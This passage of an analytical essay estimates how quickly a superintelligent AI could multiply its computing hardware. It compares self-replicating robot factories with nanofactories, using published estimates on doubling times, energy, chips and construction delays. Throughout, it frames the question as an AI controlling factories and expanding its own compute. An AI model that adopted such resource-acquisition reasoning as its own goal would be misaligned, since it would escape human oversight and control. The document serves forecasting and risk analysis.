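A rough estimate for starting molecular manufacturing might assume that the AIs control 1,000 microscopes like CBN's. At 15 atoms per hour each, these would place 360,000 atoms a day, enough for the ten million atoms of Hall's simple arm in four weeks, if every placement worked and another machine could join the pieces. The main obstacle would then no longer be the speed of each microscope, and the estimate would depend on how many rounds of chemistry the AIs needed to find a set of reactions that could build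 the arm. Nobody has published a figure for that.

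## Would ordinary robots and factories get there first?

A superintelligence that wanted more computers could use robots and ordinary machine tools to build more robots, power stations and chip plants without waiting for the first molecular machine. This route relies on processes that industry already uses, and it starts from the world's existing factories instead of a microgram of molecular machinery. But each doubling of capacity takes longer, since even a fast builder needs months to put up a large factory.

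### Robots that build robots

*The industrial explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of growth, the last of which is molecular manufacturing. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each worker advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double what each worker produces. They also think that better planning would triple what firms produce, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round down to 10, a one-off gain of a little over three doublings.

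The tripling may be too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses US statistics in which a top factory gets about 50 percent more output than an average one from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors.

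In the next stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories could make all of its own machines, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

Davidson and Hadshar start by comparing what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to add as much value as those buildings and equipment are worth. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut that time to a year or less. But much of the output is food, medicine and other things that don't help to build factories, and the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on.

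The other estimate compares a robot's earnings with its cost. A humanoid robot costs roughly $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it earns its price in five months. The number of robots would take longer than that to double, because robot makers now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production, and new factories would have to pay for themselves about ten times as fast if the number of robots doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year, though they trust this method less and in one passage write "a few years" instead. The method also assumes that robots keep earning human wages however many there are.

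The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods when they doubled about every two years.

### The maximum growth rate

Binder's method avoids most of these problems. It starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, covers electricity, ore and machining. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers. From this he calculates the maximum rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they make.

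Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and nothing wears out. Of its million tonnes of machines, half make a million tonnes of steel a year, and the other half turn that steel into a million tonnes of new machines. The stock of machines therefore grows at a rate of 1 per year. If three quarters of the machines made steel, the remaining quarter could produce only half a million tonnes of machines a year, so the growth rate would fall to 0.5 and the extra steel would go unused.

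New machines start making more machines at once, so growth compounds continuously and

doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate

At a rate of 1 per year, the stock doubles in 0.69 years, or just over eight months. The table shows Binder's results from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, converted to doubling times. Each row adds one more cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run day and night, with normal maintenance | Plants never stop |
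|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 9.8 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and their computers | 10.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 8.8 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots make little difference because they are cheap compared with the factories they work in. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the second figure in the middle column rises from 10.5 months to about 18. He also ran a coarser version of the free-labour calculation for other rich countries and got doubling times between 12 months (France) and 21 months (Germany), leaving out two countries with unreliable data.

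These figures are based on today's production methods, which firms chose because workers are expensive and loans are cheap. An automated economy could do without offices and driver's cabs, and would have little use for machines that last 30 years. It could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed far more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel. That would be an advantage if robots did the work. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

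Energy is the tightest limit. Leaving out offices and other equipment that only human workers need, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year with today's energy sources (doubling in about 7 months) and 0.48 with present-day solar panels (doubling in about 17 months). The slower rate may matter more for large increases, because Binder calculates that building an economy four times the size of today's, which takes only two doublings, would use up most of the world's oil. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate.

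Binder's short-lived solar film could double in days to weeks, which would remove most of this limit. But even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five and a half months, because the machine tool and steel industries also take time to reproduce themselves.

### Starting from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no such economy exists. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States now. Most of today's buildings and equipment can't help much, because they are houses or people are using them.

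Binder modelled the change in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using the output of power and other utilities as a measure of the economy's size. If people reinvest half of all output and new equipment takes an average of six months to come into use, utility output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Robots go from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

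A small initial investment delays growth surprisingly little. In a simpler model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national output into a separate, fully automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. An AI that controlled a modest group of factories could therefore reach the same size as a much richer rival no more than a decade or so after the rival did, if it had access to land, materials and energy.

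### Would the doublings get shorter?

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, a pattern called a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that found costs across the economy halve about once for every three doublings of production. Computer chip costs have halved five times in a single doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings for robots. They reason that if a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

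If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, then

time for doubling number k = 2^(−(k − 1)/3) years

Ten doublings then take 4.4 years instead of ten years, and the last takes six and a half weeks. If the doubling time halves with each doubling, all ten take two years. Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which would mean a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have made so far. In their middle case, robots end up doubling every few hours. In the fastest case, they end up doubling in less than a second, so the curves clearly can't hold that far. Davidson and Hadshar set the lower limit on doubling time at days or weeks, based on how fast flies and rats breed.

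Another reason for caution is Binder's finding that the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, although most goods became much cheaper to make. Manufacturers cut costs mainly by replacing workers with machines, which increased the amount of equipment needed for each product. Engineers in an automated economy would have more reason to save equipment, but past learning curves don't show how quickly they could do so.

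Construction time also limits how much better machinery can help. If a stock of machines can make a times its own mass in a year, and new machines take a time D to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gD)

| Output per year, as a multiple of the stock | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
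| 100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |

With a six-month delay, machinery that is a hundred times as productive makes the economy grow only about eight times as fast. The delay in the formula is about half the time it takes to build a factory, since materials keep arriving until just before the factory opens. For the economy to double in weeks, builders would have to finish factories in weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most large factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews might manage three to six months.

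### Chips, power and permission

Chips may be the hardest product to scale up. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that industry could double its output of the most advanced chips every year, because the supply chain is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of what a growing economy needs, and that producers can make up for long delays by expanding earlier. He conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader thought production of older types of chip would be much easier to expand.

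Binder's reply works better for robots than for AI hardware. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output, because he assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. A superintelligence that wants a thousand times as much computing needs a thousand times as many chips, unless the chips improve. An advanced chip also takes about 90 days to make. That is a minor delay if industry doubles every year, but if it doubles every two weeks, demand would grow about 86-fold before the chip was finished.

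Shortages are already slowing the growth of AI hardware. The International Energy Agency reports delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and shortages of memory and chip packaging, the step that joins finished chips together. According to an article in Scientific American, data centres use 21 percent of Ireland's electricity, and utilities are building power plants for single data-centre projects. Robots could build power lines and packaging plants faster than people do, but these shortages exist even though the AI industry has enormous sums to spend. This suggests that even a very rich AI would at first wait years for some of its equipment.

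The economists Jones and Tonetti expect a longer-lasting obstacle. In their model, automation speeds up growth only slowly because the tasks that people still do limit total production. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold increase would require automating all but one task in a thousand, including almost all physical work.

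Governments could also forbid or delay the construction. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that permits take no time. He argues that bans would not last, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. This is a fair argument over decades, but a three-year delay could still decide whether robots or nanofactories come first. A commenter on Forethought's interview with Binder thought his work showed that such growth is possible, but very little about how likely it is.

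### A thousandfold increase

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. The table compares the routes if the growth rate is the only thing that matters.

| Route | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and factories, Davidson and Hadshar's starting estimate | 1 year | 10 years |
| The same, with a learning curve | 1 year, falling to 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |
| Binder's economy with today's energy sources | 7 months | 6 years |
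| Binder's economy with today's solar panels | 17 months | 14 years |
| Nanofactories | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |

The 20 weeks start only when nanofactories exist. If the first one takes five years to develop, ordinary hardware that doubles every year will have grown 32-fold by then. If it takes ten years, ordinary industry will already have reached the target.

AI hardware could grow 32-fold in five years, even though the whole economy would need more than four years to double once, because AI hardware is still a small part of the economy. Multiplying the 30 gigawatts of AI chips sold as of 2025 by 32 gives roughly one terawatt, still well below the world's total electricity use. So the first five doublings depend mainly on chip plants and grid connections. The next five would take the total to 30 terawatts, more than the world's present energy use. Unless chips became far more efficient, the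 rest of industry would have to grow as well, at the slower rates that Binder calculated.

More efficient chips are likely. If the total stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold per year, as sales of new AI chips have, it would increase a thousandfold in seven and a half years.

Nanofactories would need more doublings because they start from almost nothing. At about 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram, 30 gigawatts of AI hardware weighs about 300,000 tonnes. Expanding that hardware a thousandfold takes ten doublings, but a one-microgram machine would need 68 to produce the same mass. At two weeks per doubling, that takes 2.6 years. A one-kilogram factory would need 38 doublings, or about a year and a half.

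Nanofactories starting from a microgram would therefore beat yearly doubling only if the first one was ready within about 7.4 years. To beat Binder's seven-month doubling, it would have to be ready within about 3.4 years. These deadlines would be later if molecular computers did much more computation per kilogram than today's racks, and earlier if the AI's ordinary chips also improved in the meantime, which seems likely.

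### How one route could lead to the other

Ordinary robots and factories could help an AI develop molecular manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar point out that some technologies may advance quickly only after physical growth has begun, because researchers need equipment to run experiments. Molecular manufacturing is a good candidate. An AI that started with 1,000 probe microscopes and doubled the number every year would have 32,000 after five years. Robots could also prepare the surfaces, make the tool molecules and build improved instruments. The AI could then try many more kinds of chemistry at once. Even an AI that expected nanofactories to be possible would therefore have good reason to build ordinary factories first.

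Smaller versions of ordinary machines may offer a middle way. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of its usual size, because most industrial processes run faster on smaller machines. Ten doublings would take just under a year. The engineer listed ovens, the flow of heat and electric motors as exceptions. Chipmaking is probably another, because many of its steps are chemical treatments that take as long on a small wafer as on a large one. Such a shop could quickly multiply machine tools and robots, but it would still have to build full-sized equipment for making chips.

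*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* goes further and argues that large self-copying machines, or mixtures of machines and engineered organisms, would have much the same practical effects as Drexler's nanotechnology. This is a reasonable case that an AI could eventually do without human industry, but a much less convincing one that it could multiply its computers within weeks, because an advanced chip alone takes three months to fabricate.
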